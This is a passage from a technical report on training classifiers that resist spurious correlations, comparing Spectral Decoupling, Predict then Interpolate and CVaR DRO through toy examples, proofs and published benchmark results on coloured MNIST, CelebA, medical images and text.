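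Weight decay gives a different result. Its penalty here is $\frac{\lambda}{2}(a^2 + b^2)$, and a feature with a larger scale needs a smaller weight to produce the same logit, so using it adds less to the penalty.

| Penalty | λ | Scale of spurious feature | Majority margin | Minority margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit penalty | 0.1 | 1 or 3 | 1.63 | 1.63 |
| Logit penalty | 0.01 | 1 or 3 | 3.36 | 3.36 |
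| Weight decay | 0.1 | 1 | 2.09 | 0.40 |
| Weight decay | 0.1 | 3 | 2.77 | −0.92 |
| Weight decay | 0.01 | 3 | 4.19 | 1.11 |

With weight decay at λ = 0.1, the model misclassifies the minority group once the spurious feature's scale exceeds about 1.34 times the stable feature's. Weaker weight decay avoids this error in this small example, but the margins stay unequal.

The logit penalty and CVaR DRO at α = 0.05 both lead to the stable rule, but at very different speeds. Suppose again that the classifier uses only the spurious feature, with 95% confidence. CVaR DRO then lowers the spurious weight and raises the stable weight at a rate of 0.95 each. The logit penalty at λ = 0.01 lowers the spurious weight at a rate of 0.029 and raises the stable weight at 0.069. At λ = 0.1 the stable weight falls at first, because the two features usually agree and reducing either weight shrinks the logits.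 It recovers later, as the spurious weight approaches zero.

### A rival explanation: equal margins

Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, accept that Spectral Decoupling works but explain it differently. They attribute shortcut learning to the tendency of ordinary training to produce large margins. When a linear classifier can separate the training data, continued training with the logistic loss moves it towards the max-margin solution, which has the smallest weights that still give every example a margin of at least one.

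Their test case resembles the clean example with noise added. One feature always matches the label, the spurious feature matches it 90% of the time and has ten times the scale, and 298 other features are noise. A linear classifier trained with ERM on 1,000 examples reached 100% training accuracy. On test data where the spurious feature matched the label only 10% of the time, its accuracy stayed below 40%, even though the training loss fell to about one billionth. As in the simulation by Idrissi and colleagues, the classifier had used the noise features to memorise the minority examples. Puli and colleagues proved that the max-margin solution relies more on the spurious feature than on the stable one if the minority is small enough, the spurious feature's scale is large enough and there are enough noise features.

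Weight decay was a poor remedy. In a version with 800 features, the best setting brought test accuracy to only about 50%, and stronger decay made it worse than no decay. Their explanation, which also applies to the table above, is that penalising large weights favours a large-scale spurious feature, because the model can use it with small weights.

They also proved that a linear classifier with the same margin on every training example must use only the stable feature, provided there are fewer features than examples. The logit penalty favours equal margins, as do three other losses they designed to stop margins from growing. All of them beat ERM on this data. Theorem 2 cannot explain these results, because its assumption that $U$ is close to the identity fails here.

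The two explanations overlap. In the decoupled equation every example has the same end point, $\log\frac{1-\beta}{\beta} = \frac{\beta}{\lambda}$, so the theory of Pezeshki and colleagues also predicts equal margins. But the two results apply to different cases. The full cancellation requires at least as many independent features as training examples, since otherwise $U U^\top$ is not the identity. The proof that equal margins single out the stable feature requires fewer features than examples, because with more, a classifier can also equalise its margins by memorising noise.

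Beck, Bar-Sinai and Levi (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Logit Regularization*, find the same boundary for linear classifiers with a noise-free feature. Any convex logit penalty leads to perfect accuracy on new data exactly when there are fewer features than examples. This guarantee does not cover large networks, which have far more parameters than training images. Puli and colleagues nevertheless found improvements in such networks, which they also trained with some weight decay.

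Beck and colleagues give a more general account, in which the penalty gathers the margins around a finite target and the weights approach the direction of Fisher's linear discriminant, along which the two classes lie furthest apart relative to the spread within each class. A feature with no spread within each class, such as the stable feature in the clean example, then receives all the weight. Their theory also predicts that accuracy should jump as soon as there is any penalty and then depend little on λ, and they confirmed this for a linear classifier on features from a pretrained network. With a very weak penalty, the classifier first overfits and takes longer and longer to recover as λ approaches zero.

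### Coloured MNIST and CIFAR

Pezeshki and colleagues tested the method on coloured MNIST, which contains handwritten digits coloured red or green. The task is to tell digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. A quarter of the labels are deliberately flipped, so digit shape can predict the label at most 75% of the time. Colour matches the label for 90% of images in one training environment and 80% in the other, but for only 10% in the test data.

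| Method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Uses environment labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 91.1% | 23.7% | no |
| Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) | 70.5% | 67.1% | yes |
| Risk extrapolation (REx) | 71.5% | 68.7% | yes |
| Spectral Decoupling | 70.0% | 68.4% | no |
| ERM on greyscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% | no |

IRM and REx train a classifier to work equally well in every environment, so they need each example's environment label. Spectral Decoupling matched them using the pooled data without these labels.

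Spectral Decoupling still learned colour. In a follow-up probe, the researchers removed the digits from the test images and kept only the misleading colour. ERM and Spectral Decoupling both scored 9.4%, so both had learned to use colour, while IRM scored 49.6%, close to guessing. But Spectral Decoupling was less confident, with a prediction entropy of 0.41 compared with 0.00 for ERM, which means complete certainty. With the digits restored, shape could therefore override colour more often, and Spectral Decoupling reached 67.2% accuracy against 23.9% for ERM. The Spectral Decoupling network had not reached the solution of the clean example, in which the spurious feature gets no weight.

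Coloured MNIST is closer to the noisy two-feature example. Colour matches the label in about 85% of the pooled training data and is a better guide than shape, so the equal-margin argument does not favour shape. The result depended on tuning. The network trained without a penalty until step 450 and then with a very small one (λ = 0.00002), and the researchers chose these settings by accuracy in the test environment. They tuned every method this way and present the result only as evidence that the penalty can influence which features a network learns. They also note that ordinary overfitting began at step 450, so it might be possible to choose when to start the penalty without test data.

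Other experiments measured robustness to adversarial perturbations, which are tiny changes to an image computed to cause a mistake. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, the penalty raised accuracy on perturbed images from 30.1% to 67.7% and left accuracy on normal images at about 93%. On CIFAR-100, with a hundred classes, accuracy on perturbed images rose from 14.3% to 24.9%. Larger values of λ lowered accuracy on normal images. These results fit the two-moons picture, in which a network that uses more features keeps its boundary further from the data, but the experiments involve no minority group.

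### A variant with four hyperparameters

For CelebA, Pezeshki and colleagues changed the penalty to

$$\frac{\lambda_y}{2} \left(\hat{y} - \gamma_y\right)^2$$

with separate values of λ and γ for each class. The penalty now pulls logits towards the target γ instead of towards zero, and it can be stronger for one class than for the other. The researchers state that this version decouples the features too. They introduced it because the classes are unequal, with 5.65 times as many examples in the larger class as in the smaller one, and because it worked better than the original. Their search led to λ = 0.088 and γ = 0.44 for the larger class, and λ = 0.012 and γ = 2.5 for the smaller.

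With these values, worst-group accuracy was about twice that of their ERM baseline. But they chose all four values to maximise worst-group performance, which requires group labels on the tuning data. Separate settings for each class can also compensate for the overall shortage of blond people in the data, so the gain may not come from decoupling alone.

### Tests in medical imaging and with several biases

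Pohjonen, Stürenberg and colleagues (2021), in *Spectral decoupling for training transferable neural networks in medical imaging*, used the method to detect prostate cancer in microscope images. To create a spurious feature, they cut small squares out of 25% of the healthy training images and 2.5% of the cancerous ones. In the test set, every cancerous image had squares cut out and no healthy image did.

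Networks with weight decay reached 75.2% accuracy on this test, and the original logit penalty brought no improvement. The variant with four hyperparameters reached 83.7%, close to the 87.5% of networks trained on images that all had the squares, but only after extensive tuning on the test set. Small changes to its hyperparameters lowered accuracy considerably. This sensitivity is hard to reconcile with the linear theory, in which the strength of the penalty barely matters.

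The original penalty did better without a planted bias. Pohjonen and colleagues trained networks on slides from a hospital in Helsinki and tested them on four datasets that differed increasingly from the training data. The penalty's advantage over weight decay grew from 0.35 percentage points on the most similar images to 9.5 points on images from a Dutch hospital. Some of the 9.5 points probably reflect differences in how the hospitals stain tissue, since adjusting the colours raised the accuracy of the networks with weight decay by 7.5 points. The penalty still did better than weight decay after this adjustment.

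Their third experiment, on detecting COVID-19 in chest X-rays, separates general robustness from resistance to spurious features. The first training set took its positive and negative cases from similar sources. The second added many negative cases from a single hospital in Valencia, so a network could do well by recognising where an image came from. Networks with the logit penalty performed better on outside data with both training sets. But the added images lowered performance almost equally with either method, by 0.065 and 0.067 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The researchers conclude that the penalty did not stop the networks from using the hospital as a cue, and that its advantage more likely came from robustness to other differences between the datasets.

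Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2021), in *An Investigation of Critical Issues in Bias Mitigation Techniques*, compared seven methods using the same network and tuning procedure for each dataset. Their Biased MNIST dataset places a digit in a grid along with seven spurious features, including the colour of the digit, the background and the texture. Each spurious feature matches the digit 70% of the time in training but only at chance level in the test. Spectral Decoupling averaged 41.3% accuracy across groups, slightly below the 42.0% of ordinary training, while the best method reached 56.6%. The penalty should suit this kind of problem, because the digit identifies the label, as the stable feature does in the clean example. However, the theory of starvation considers two features at a time, and a penalty that reduces reliance on one spurious feature may leave six others to use. On a dataset of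 questions about photographs, Spectral Decoupling did best of all the methods, with 46.9% against 44.8% for ordinary training.

### Which features the penalty can recover

Pezeshki and colleagues compare the problem to a chess book in which red arrows mark the best moves. A network can get every position in the book right by following the arrows, even though the book also contains everything it needs to learn chess. They see no harm in the network learning to follow the arrows, as long as it learns chess too.

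The method's main assumption is that the wanted feature is present in the training data and predicts the label there, but is weaker than the spurious one. "Weaker" refers to the strength $s_j$ in the theory, as when a feature has a small scale or takes long to learn. This assumption leaves open whether real networks fail to learn such features or learn them but give them too little weight. If the dominant feature is the one that still predicts the label when the model is used, gradient starvation helps by keeping the network from fitting weaker features that may be noise, and the logit penalty would remove that protection.

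A feature can also be weak because it is unreliable, and the penalty does not correct for that. Other things being equal, Fisher's discriminant gives more weight to a feature with less spread. If the stable feature is noisier than the spurious one in the training data, nothing in the penalty favours the stable feature.

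## Predict then Interpolate: regroup the data by another environment's mistakes

The logit penalty cannot favour a stable feature that is noisier than the spurious one, because a single training set does not show which of the two will keep its relation to the label. Data from several environments can show this. A spurious feature may match the label in 90% of the scans from one hospital and 80% of the scans from another, while the stable feature is equally reliable in both. *Predict then Interpolate* (Bao, Chang and Barzilay, 2021) exploits such differences by applying a classifier trained in one environment to data from another and using its mistakes to form groups.

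### Why the environments themselves make poor groups

Running group DRO with the environments as groups is simpler, but it fails if the spurious feature helps in every environment, even to different degrees. Group DRO protects against mixtures of its groups, and if the feature usually predicts the right label in each environment, it also does so in any mixture of them.

In the noisy two-feature example, the spurious feature matches the label for 100% of examples in the first environment and 90% in the second, so it matches for at least 90% of any mixture. Group DRO learns the best classifier for the second environment, because that one is harder. This classifier gives the spurious feature a weight of ln(0.9/0.1), about 2.20, and the stable feature a weight of 1.39. The spurious weight is lower than ERM's 2.94, but the classifier still follows the spurious feature whenever the two disagree,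 so its accuracy on both minority groups is 0%. Group DRO over environments would work only if the spurious feature were negatively correlated with the label in at least one of them, since some mixture would then cancel the correlation.

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) instead looks for an internal representation of the input for which the same final classifier is best in every training environment. Bao and colleagues object that a network can meet this condition without giving up the spurious feature. In the extreme case, the representation could encode the label itself. The same classifier would then be best in every environment, even if the network had used spurious features to work out the label.

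### The three stages

Predict then Interpolate keeps group DRO but builds better groups for it:

1. For each environment $E_i$, train a separate classifier $f_i$ on that environment alone. These classifiers may use any feature that helps.
2. Apply each $f_i$ to every other environment $E_j$, and split $E_j$ into the examples that $f_i$ labels correctly and those it gets wrong.
3. Train a new classifier to minimise the worst loss over all mixtures of these parts.

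The second stage is based on the idea that a classifier trained in an environment where the spurious feature is very reliable will depend on it too much in other environments. Its mistakes there pick out the examples in which the feature points to the wrong label. Since $f_i$ never trains on $E_j$, it cannot avoid these mistakes by memorising the examples.

"Interpolate" refers to the mixtures in the third stage. As with known groups, no mixture can be worse than its worst part, so this stage is ordinary group DRO with the parts as its groups.

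Two environments produce up to four parts, and $n$ environments produce up to $2n(n-1)$. At each step, Bao and colleagues' implementation draws a batch from every part and updates the network on the part with the highest loss. With four parts, this takes roughly four times as long as ERM, and training the extra classifiers in the first stage adds little time. Like Sagawa and colleagues, Bao and colleagues use strong regularisation to prevent memorisation.

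### The noisy two-feature example

Bao and colleagues use this same example to explain their method. The first environment's classifier, $f_1$, ignores the stable feature and follows the spurious one, which is always right there. In the second environment, it is wrong exactly where the spurious feature is wrong, in 10% of the examples:

| Spurious feature | Stable feature | Second environment | Correct part | Wrong part | Equal mixture |
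|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | 72% | 80% | 0% | 40% |
| right | wrong | 18% | 20% | 0% | 10% |
| wrong | right | 8% | 0% | 80% | 40% |
| wrong | wrong | 2% | 0% | 20% | 10% |

The correlation between the spurious feature and the label is +1 in the correct part and −1 in the wrong part. It is zero in an equal mixture of the two, while the stable feature still matches the label in 80% of cases. Bao and colleagues call a distribution with no spurious correlation an oracle distribution. In general, nobody knows which mixture produces it, so they minimise the worst loss over all mixtures.

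In this example, doing so gives exactly the stable rule. For any classifier, the higher of the two parts' losses is at least their average, which is the loss on the equal mixture. The spurious feature carries no information in that mixture, so the best classifier for it puts a weight of zero on the spurious feature and 1.39 on the stable one, with a loss of 0.50 nats. Because this classifier doesn't use the spurious feature, its loss is also 0.50 on each part, so no other classifier can have a lower worst loss. The classifier from group DRO over environments has a loss of 0.10 on the correct part and 1.67 on the wrong part.

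The method also uses the second environment's classifier, $f_2$, to split the first environment. Like $f_1$, it follows the spurious feature when the two features disagree, and in the first environment that feature always predicts the label correctly. The wrong part is therefore empty, and the correct part is the whole first environment. This has the same composition as the correct part in the table, so it leaves the solution unchanged.

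The final classifier is 80% accurate on all four groups, the same as group DRO with the true group labels.

### What the theorems guarantee

The theory extends the example to other strengths of the spurious feature. As before, let $s$ and $c$ be the labels (+1 or −1) that the spurious and stable features point to. Let $P_i(c,s,y)$ be the joint distribution of $c$, $s$ and the true label $y$ in environment $E_i$.

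Proposition 1 describes the two parts. Suppose that $f_i$ has learned the true conditional probability $P_i(y \mid c,s)$ of each label in its own environment. If $r$ is the share of $E_j$ that it labels correctly, then

$$P_j = r\,P_j^{\text{correct}} + (1-r)\,P_j^{\text{wrong}}$$

$$P_j^{\text{correct}} \propto P_j(c,s,y)\,P_i(y \mid c,s), \qquad P_j^{\text{wrong}} \propto P_j(c,s,y)\,P_i(-y \mid c,s)$$

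The classifier predicts the wrong label, $-y$, with probability $P_i(-y \mid c,s)$, so the frequency of each kind of example in the wrong part is its frequency in $E_j$ times that probability. The probabilities of the two labels sum to one, so the two parts add up to $E_j$.

Theorem 1 concerns the covariance between the spurious feature and the label, which is positive if the feature tends to point to the right label and negative if it tends to point to the wrong one. The theorem requires the following:

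- Each environment's classifier has learned the true conditional probability, as in Proposition 1.
- The two labels are equally common in both environments and in every part.
- Among examples with the same label, the spurious and stable features are independent.
- Each value of the spurious feature is equally common in both environments (matching marginals).
- The stable feature has the same joint distribution with the label in both environments, which is what makes it stable.

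If the covariance is larger in $E_i$ than in $E_j$, it is negative among the mistakes $f_i$ makes on $E_j$ and positive among the mistakes $f_j$ makes on $E_i$.

The proof reduces to comparing two products. Let $p_i$ be the probability that $s = +1$ in $E_i$ when the label is +1, and $q_i$ the same probability when the label is −1. A larger covariance in $E_i$ than in $E_j$ means $p_i - q_i > p_j - q_j$. Matching marginals mean $p_i + q_i = p_j + q_j$. Together these give $p_i > p_j$ and $q_i < q_j$.

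Now take the mistakes of $f_i$ on $E_j$ in which $s = +1$, for any fixed value of the stable feature. Using Proposition 1, Bayes' rule and independence, the frequencies of the two labels among them are in the ratio

$$\frac{\text{label} +1}{\text{label} -1} = \frac{p_j\, q_i}{q_j\, p_i} < 1$$

The terms involving the stable feature cancel because its relation to the label is the same in both environments. Among the mistakes, $s = +1$ therefore occurs with the label −1 more often than with +1, and since the labels are balanced, the covariance is negative. Swapping the environments reverses the inequality. In the noisy example, $p_1 = 1$, $q_1 = 0$, $p_2 = 0.9$ and $q_2 = 0.1$, so the ratio is zero and the spurious feature disagrees with the label in every mistake.

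If the feature usually indicates the right label in both environments, one part now has a negative covariance and another a positive one, so some mixture of them has zero covariance. If it usually indicates the wrong label in both, the mistakes of $f_j$ on $E_i$ are the part with positive covariance. The proof covers two labels and a spurious feature with two values. Bao and colleagues extend it to more classes by treating each class as a yes-or-no question.

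Theorem 2 drops the assumptions of independence and matching marginals, but it gives only an upper bound on the covariance among the mistakes. The bound equals the covariance among the correct predictions of $f_i$ in its own environment times their share of that environment, minus the same product for its correct predictions in $E_j$, all divided by the share of mistakes in $E_j$. (The published formula inverts these weights.) The bound can be positive, so the correlation need not reverse. In the noisy example, it is (1 × 1 − 0.9 × 1)/0.1 = 1, which restricts nothing, because the covariance between two such features cannot exceed 1. The theoretical case for the method therefore depends on Theorem 1 and its assumptions.

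### When the stable feature is the stronger one

Proposition 1 assumes that the classifier draws its prediction at random, so that it predicts a label with a probability of 70% only 70% of the time. An ordinary classifier always predicts the more probable label. This difference does not affect $f_1$ in the noisy example, because $f_1$ is always certain, but it matters a great deal if the stable feature is imperfect but more reliable than the spurious one.

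Suppose the stable feature is still right in 80% of cases, but the spurious feature is right in 70% of the first environment and 60% of the second. With ordinary predictions, both classifiers follow the stable feature whenever the two features disagree, so they make mistakes exactly where the stable feature is wrong. The stable feature's correlation with the label is therefore +1 in the correct parts and −1 in the wrong parts, while the spurious feature is as reliable as before in all of them. The third stage gives the stable feature a weight of zero and learns the spurious rule, which has 65% average accuracy and 0% on the minority groups. ERM would learn the stable rule and reach 80% on every group.

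Theorem 1 still holds here for random predictions, with which the spurious feature would be right in only about 39% of the first classifier's mistakes on the second environment. But splitting the data by ordinary predictions discards the feature that should be kept. The method therefore also relies on the spurious feature being strong enough to determine the classifiers' mistakes.

Label noise can cause the same problem, because it makes the stable feature less reliable. Bao, Chang and Barzilay (2022), in *Learning Stable Classifiers by Transferring Unstable Features*, acknowledge that the theory leaves out label noise, but note that the method works on coloured digits with some deliberately wrong labels. There, digit shape matches the label in 75% of the training images, and colour matches it in 80% or 90%, depending on the environment. Colour predicts the label better than shape in both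 environments, so the mistakes still reveal it. The experiments do not show what would happen if noise were the main cause of the mistakes.

### Degenerate parts and the upper bound

A part is empty when a classifier makes no mistakes, which can happen in the clean two-feature example. Both features always match the label in the first environment, so the data there does not determine which one $f_1$ uses. If $f_1$ learns the spurious feature faster and uses it, its mistakes on the second environment are exactly the minority examples, and the third stage finds the stable rule. If $f_1$ uses the stable feature, it makes no mistakes. The parts are then the two environments, and the grouping does not discourage the final network from using the spurious feature. Proposition 1 does not determine which case occurs, because the first environment contains no examples in which the features disagree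 and therefore defines no true conditional probability for them.

A classifier can also predict the same label for every example. Bao and colleagues saw this on CelebA, where they used women and men as the two environments. Because so few of the men are blond, the classifier trained on men labelled every woman as dark-haired. Splitting the women by whether its prediction was correct therefore only separated the dark-haired women from the blond ones, which gave no new information about other biases, such as hats or glasses. The classifier trained on women split the men more usefully.

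The method also needs environments in which the spurious feature differs in strength. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) notes the same requirement for IRM.

Even with useful parts, the third stage minimises only an upper bound on the loss on the oracle distribution. The bound is the worst loss over all mixtures, and the oracle distribution is one of them. Bao and colleagues describe their objective this way. If the worst part is hard for another reason, such as ambiguous examples, the best classifier for it may still use the spurious feature. In the noisy example the bound is exact, because the loss is 0.50 on both parts and on their equal mixture.

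### Ten-class coloured MNIST and beer reviews

Bao and colleagues tested the method on a harder version of coloured MNIST with ten digits and ten colours. Wrong labels and misleading colours are as common as in the two-class version, so colour again matches the label in only 10% of the test data. They chose the settings and decided when to stop training using held-out images from the training environments, where colour still predicted the label well.

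| Method | Validation accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 81.21% | 15.65% |
| IRM | 80.41% | 12.89% |
| Regret minimisation (RGM) | 81.41% | 13.97% |
| Group DRO over environments and labels | 80.65% | 16.05% |
| Predict then Interpolate | 71.16% | 71.56% |
| Oracle: group DRO using the true colours | 72.28% | 70.04% |

Regret minimisation treats part of the training data as an unseen environment and penalises features that do not carry over to it. Both regret minimisation and IRM learned stable features when the researchers tuned them on data from the test environment. When tuned on validation data from the training environments, they only matched ERM, even though the researchers tried 21 times as many settings for them as for the other methods.

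Predict then Interpolate matched the oracle and came close to 75%, the highest accuracy possible from digit shape alone. Its 1.5-point lead over the oracle is probably due to chance, because both methods should end up with the same groups. An ideal classifier for either training environment follows colour when colour and shape disagree, so its mistakes on the other environment are exactly the images with misleading colours. But on validation data, which resembles the training set, the method was ten points less accurate than ERM.

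These figures show that Predict then Interpolate can work without any samples from the environment where the bias reverses. They are not comparable with Spectral Decoupling's 68.4%, which comes from a two-class version of the task and from settings chosen on test data.

The second test used beer reviews that rate a beer's look, aroma or palate as positive or negative. Bao and colleagues added an artificial word to each review. The word agreed with the rating in 90% of one training environment, 80% of the other and 10% of the test data. They did not add label noise. Averaged over the three review tasks and coloured MNIST, Predict then Interpolate beat the best competing method by 20.06 percentage points when the validation data came from the training environments, and by 12.97 points when it came from the test environment. On average it came within about two points of the oracle.

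As the theory requires, the artificial word and the colour correlated positively with the label in both training environments and negatively among the wrong predictions. In a sample review containing the complaint "surprisingly tiny head" and the artificial word linked to positive ratings, only Predict then Interpolate and the oracle ignored the artificial word and predicted a negative rating. IRM and regret minimisation gave more weight to "tiny" than ERM did, but still relied heavily on the artificial word.

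The method's match with the oracle on beer reviews may depend on the training setup. The 2022 experiments used similar data but drew validation reviews from only one training environment. In those experiments, the method scored about 70% for look (oracle 80%), 68% for aroma (oracle 77%) and 57% to 59% for palate (oracle 74%). On coloured digits, the method again matched the oracle.

### Cancer abstracts with biases nobody labelled

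In the digit and review experiments, the researchers planted one spurious feature and made its strength differ between environments. ASK2ME, a collection of medical paper abstracts, is closer to real use. The task is to decide whether an abstract is informative about cancer risk in people who carry a gene mutation. The right answer does not depend on which disease the paper discusses, but a classifier can learn a link between the two from how the abstracts were collected.

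Bao and colleagues made one environment from 2,227 training abstracts that do not mention breast cancer and another from 1,394 that do. They chose settings by worst-group accuracy on held-out data, grouping abstracts by whether they mention breast cancer and by their label. Then they measured worst-group accuracy separately for 17 diseases or disease categories, 16 of which they had not used in training or tuning.

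| Method | Worst-group accuracy, average over 17 attributes | Average group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 54.80% | 77.73% |
| IRM | 57.86% | 79.18% |
| Regret minimisation (RGM) | 60.81% | 79.03% |
| Group DRO over breast cancer and the label | 67.34% | 77.58% |
| Predict then Interpolate | 74.14% | 83.15% |

Group DRO improved on ERM for most of the other diseases. Predict then Interpolate did better than group DRO on 13 of the 17 attributes, equally well on two and worse on two. Worst-group accuracy rose from 51.0% to 78.9% for prostate cancer but fell from 77.3% to 69.2% for polyp syndrome.

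A split based on breast cancer can help with other diseases because of how their correlations with the label differ between the parts. In the two environments, a disease's correlation with the label often had the same sign but a different strength. Of the 15 attributes the researchers examined, however, 13 had opposite correlations in different parts. Each disease needs a different mixture of the parts to cancel its correlation. Minimising the worst loss over all mixtures covers every disease at once, so nobody has to find the right mixture for each.

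The scores for individual diseases are imprecise. For kidney cancer, each of the five methods scored 16.7%, 33.3% or 50.0%, which suggests that the worst group contained only a few abstracts. The average over 17 attributes is more reliable, although the attributes are not independent tests because they come from the same abstracts. On CelebA, where group DRO already performed well, the average gain was smaller.

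### Transferring the spurious feature to another task

When data has no environment labels, some researchers also use mistakes to try to infer a useful split from the single dataset. *Learning to Split for Automatic Bias Detection* (Bao and Barzilay, 2022) searches for a split where a classifier trained on one part fails to generalise to the other. *Discovering environments with XRM* (2023) compares two classifiers trained on random halves of the data.

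The follow-up by Bao and colleagues takes environment labels from a related task instead. A desert or grass background may mislead both a classifier that separates camels from cows and one that separates antelopes from sheep. If only the first task has several environments, the classifier's mistakes on that task can reveal that the background is a spurious feature for both.

The procedure runs the first two stages of Predict then Interpolate on the source task. Among examples with the same label, those that a classifier from another environment gets right should have similar spurious features, which should differ from those of the examples it gets wrong. The researchers prove this for averages over large batches, under assumptions like those of Theorem 1. They then train a network to map examples with the same outcome close together, so that distance in its output reflects the spurious feature.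 Finally, they use the network to cluster the target task's examples within each label and run group DRO over the clusters.

In one experiment, the source task was to recognise odd digits and the target task was to recognise even ones, with misleading colours in both. On the target task, ERM reached 12.3% accuracy, the transfer method 69.1% and an oracle given the colours 68.7%. A new classifier that reused the internal features of a Predict then Interpolate classifier reached only 14.4%, although the original classifier had scored 70.9% on the source task. The original classifier's final predictions did not depend on colour, but its internal features still encoded colour, and the new classifier relied on it.

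The transfer method, tuned on data with the same bias as the target training set, averaged 79.3% over 12 pairs of tasks, compared with 55.2% for ERM and 79.6% for the oracle. It cannot help if the two tasks share no spurious feature.

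## Does a high loss mark the minority group?

CVaR DRO has no second environment to help find misleading examples, so it must identify them by their loss under the current classifier. This works in the clean two-feature example, where the minority examples have the highest losses as long as the classifier relies on the spurious feature. In real data, wrong labels and ambiguous inputs also produce high losses.

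*Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) makes a similar point about group DRO. Group DRO compares groups by their absolute loss, which is informative only if every group can reach the same loss. The paper therefore compares groups by their excess loss, which is a group's loss minus the lowest loss achievable for that group. CVaR DRO does not use groups, so it cannot make this correction.

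### Counting mistakes instead of measuring loss

Accuracy depends only on the number of mistakes, so the matching loss is the zero-one loss, which is 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct prediction. Under this loss, no classifier has a lower CVaR than the one with the lowest average error.

The proof is short. Suppose that a classifier gets $k$ of the $n$ training examples wrong. The worst-case weights put as much as the cap allows on those mistakes, which is $1/(\alpha n)$ each, until the weights sum to one. Hence

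$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha^{0/1} = \min\left(1, \frac{k}{\alpha n}\right) = \min\left(1, \frac{\text{error}}{\alpha}\right)$$

This CVaR never falls when the average error rises, so a classifier with the lowest average error also has the lowest CVaR. *Boosted CVaR Classification* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) adds that exactly the same classifiers minimise both if the lowest achievable error is below α. In the noisy two-feature example at α = 0.2, the spurious rule has a CVaR of 0.05/0.2 = 0.25, while the stable rule has the worst possible value, 0.2/0.2 = 1.

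In *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* (2016), Hu, Niu and colleagues had already proved the equivalent result for f-divergences, a family of measures of how distributions differ that includes chi-square. One consequence is that choosing hyperparameters by the zero-one CVaR on held-out data, which requires no group labels, just selects the settings with the highest average accuracy.

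Networks train on the log loss, which also depends on confidence, so the result does not show what CVaR training does. Hu and colleagues partly extend it. For smooth f-divergences, unlimited data and a classifier that can be any function, they show that DRO with the logistic loss still has a solution that predicts the same labels as the most accurate classifier. With limited data and an ordinary two-class model, every stationary point of DRO training is also a stationary point of ERM with a steeper loss, which punishes large errors more and so makes training more sensitive to outliers.

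None of this counts against CVaR in the clean example, where the stable rule is also the most accurate one.

Hu and colleagues propose limiting the reweighting by giving all examples in a category the same weight. This requires group labels, because the user must first sort the training data into categories, for instance by when and where it originated. They tested this on four datasets whose classes contained subcategories, and measured the error when the subcategories' proportions shifted unfavourably. Unrestricted DRO did worse than ERM on all four. On a letter recognition dataset, its error was 60.1%, compared with 52.1% for ERM and 43.0% for the restricted version.

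Zhai and colleagues avoid groups by using a randomised classifier, which picks one of several models at random for each prediction. Suppose five models each have 90% accuracy, and at least four of them are right on every example. Each model alone has a zero-one CVaR of 1 at α = 0.1. The random mixture has the same average accuracy, but its chance of a mistake is at most 0.2 on any example, so its CVaR is 0.2. To build such a mixture, Zhai and colleagues train a sequence of models, each time giving more weight to the examples that earlier models got wrong, and then compute the best mixing probabilities on validation data. On four datasets, including CelebA, the mixtures had a lower CVaR than ERM at small α. Training thirty models took three to six times as long as training one. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that if a randomised classifier decides credit card applications, a rejected applicant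 can keep reapplying until they are approved.

### The noisy two-feature example

The table below shows what CVaR with the log loss learns from the pooled noisy version of the example, in which the spurious feature is right in 95% of cases and the stable one in 80%. The calculation is new to this report.

| α | Weight on spurious feature | Weight on stable feature | CVaR (nats) | Minority accuracy |
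|---|---|---|---|---|
| up to 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0.69 | 50%, by guessing |
| 0.15 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.64 | 0% |
| 0.20 | 1.10 | 0 | 0.56 | 0% |
| 0.50 | 2.41 | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0% |
| 1 (ERM) | 2.94 | 1.39 | 0.16 | 0% |

For α up to 0.10, the best classifier gives both labels a probability of one half for every input. This is because some examples can be paired with others that have the same features but the opposite label. Both features are wrong in 1% of the data, which can be paired with another 1% in which both are right. Only the stable feature is right in 4% of the data, which can be paired with 4% in which only the spurious feature is right. These pairs make up 10% of the data, and within them the features do not help predict the label. If α is at most 0.10, the permitted weights can fall entirely on these pairs, so the lowest possible CVaR is ln 2, or 0.69 nats, which a classifier reaches by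 predicting one half everywhere.

When α is above 0.10, CVaR relies on the spurious feature. The minority examples make up 5% of the data and each gets the maximum weight, for a total of 0.05/α. The best confidence in the spurious feature is therefore 1 − 0.05/α, or 0.75 at α = 0.2. The model doesn't use the stable feature until α exceeds 0.2875, and above that the feature only adjusts the confidence, as under ERM.

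Minimizing CVaR does not produce the stable rule at any value of α. At α = 0.2, the stable rule misclassifies enough examples to fill the worst 20%, so its CVaR is at least 0.69 however low its confidence. The stable rule, which group DRO would choose, therefore does no better than guessing on CVaR. The guarantee for groups larger than α still holds, but for α up to 0.10 it is uninformative because it bounds their error rates only at 100%.

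**A high loss marks the minority only while the classifier still relies on the spurious feature**, which explains the failure. Under the ERM classifier, the 5% of examples with the highest loss are exactly the minority. Under the stable rule, which the classifier follows once training has succeeded, the highest losses fall on the noisy 20% of examples, in which the stable feature is wrong. Of these, 19 in 20 come from the majority groups, the same proportion as in the whole dataset.

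Two refinements described earlier do not help. With the zero-one loss, the best randomised classifier is a fair coin for α below 0.10 and the spurious rule above it. Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong's version of CVaR averages the loss over the labels that an input could have. It returns the ERM classifier instead of predicting one half, because the ERM classifier already has the lowest possible average loss for every input.

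### DORO: discard the very highest losses

In *DORO*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) found a similar problem in real data. They trained networks on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. Both CVaR and chi-square DRO were less accurate than ERM, and their accuracy fluctuated during training. The researchers then trained a network with ERM, removed the 200 training examples with the highest loss, and repeated this until they had removed 1,000 of the 5,049 examples. Both DRO methods were accurate and stable on the remaining data. When the researchers flipped 20% of the remaining labels at random, both DRO methods became much worse, while ERM hardly suffered. The label-flipping result is stronger evidence than the first, because removing the hardest fifth of a dataset makes any method look better.

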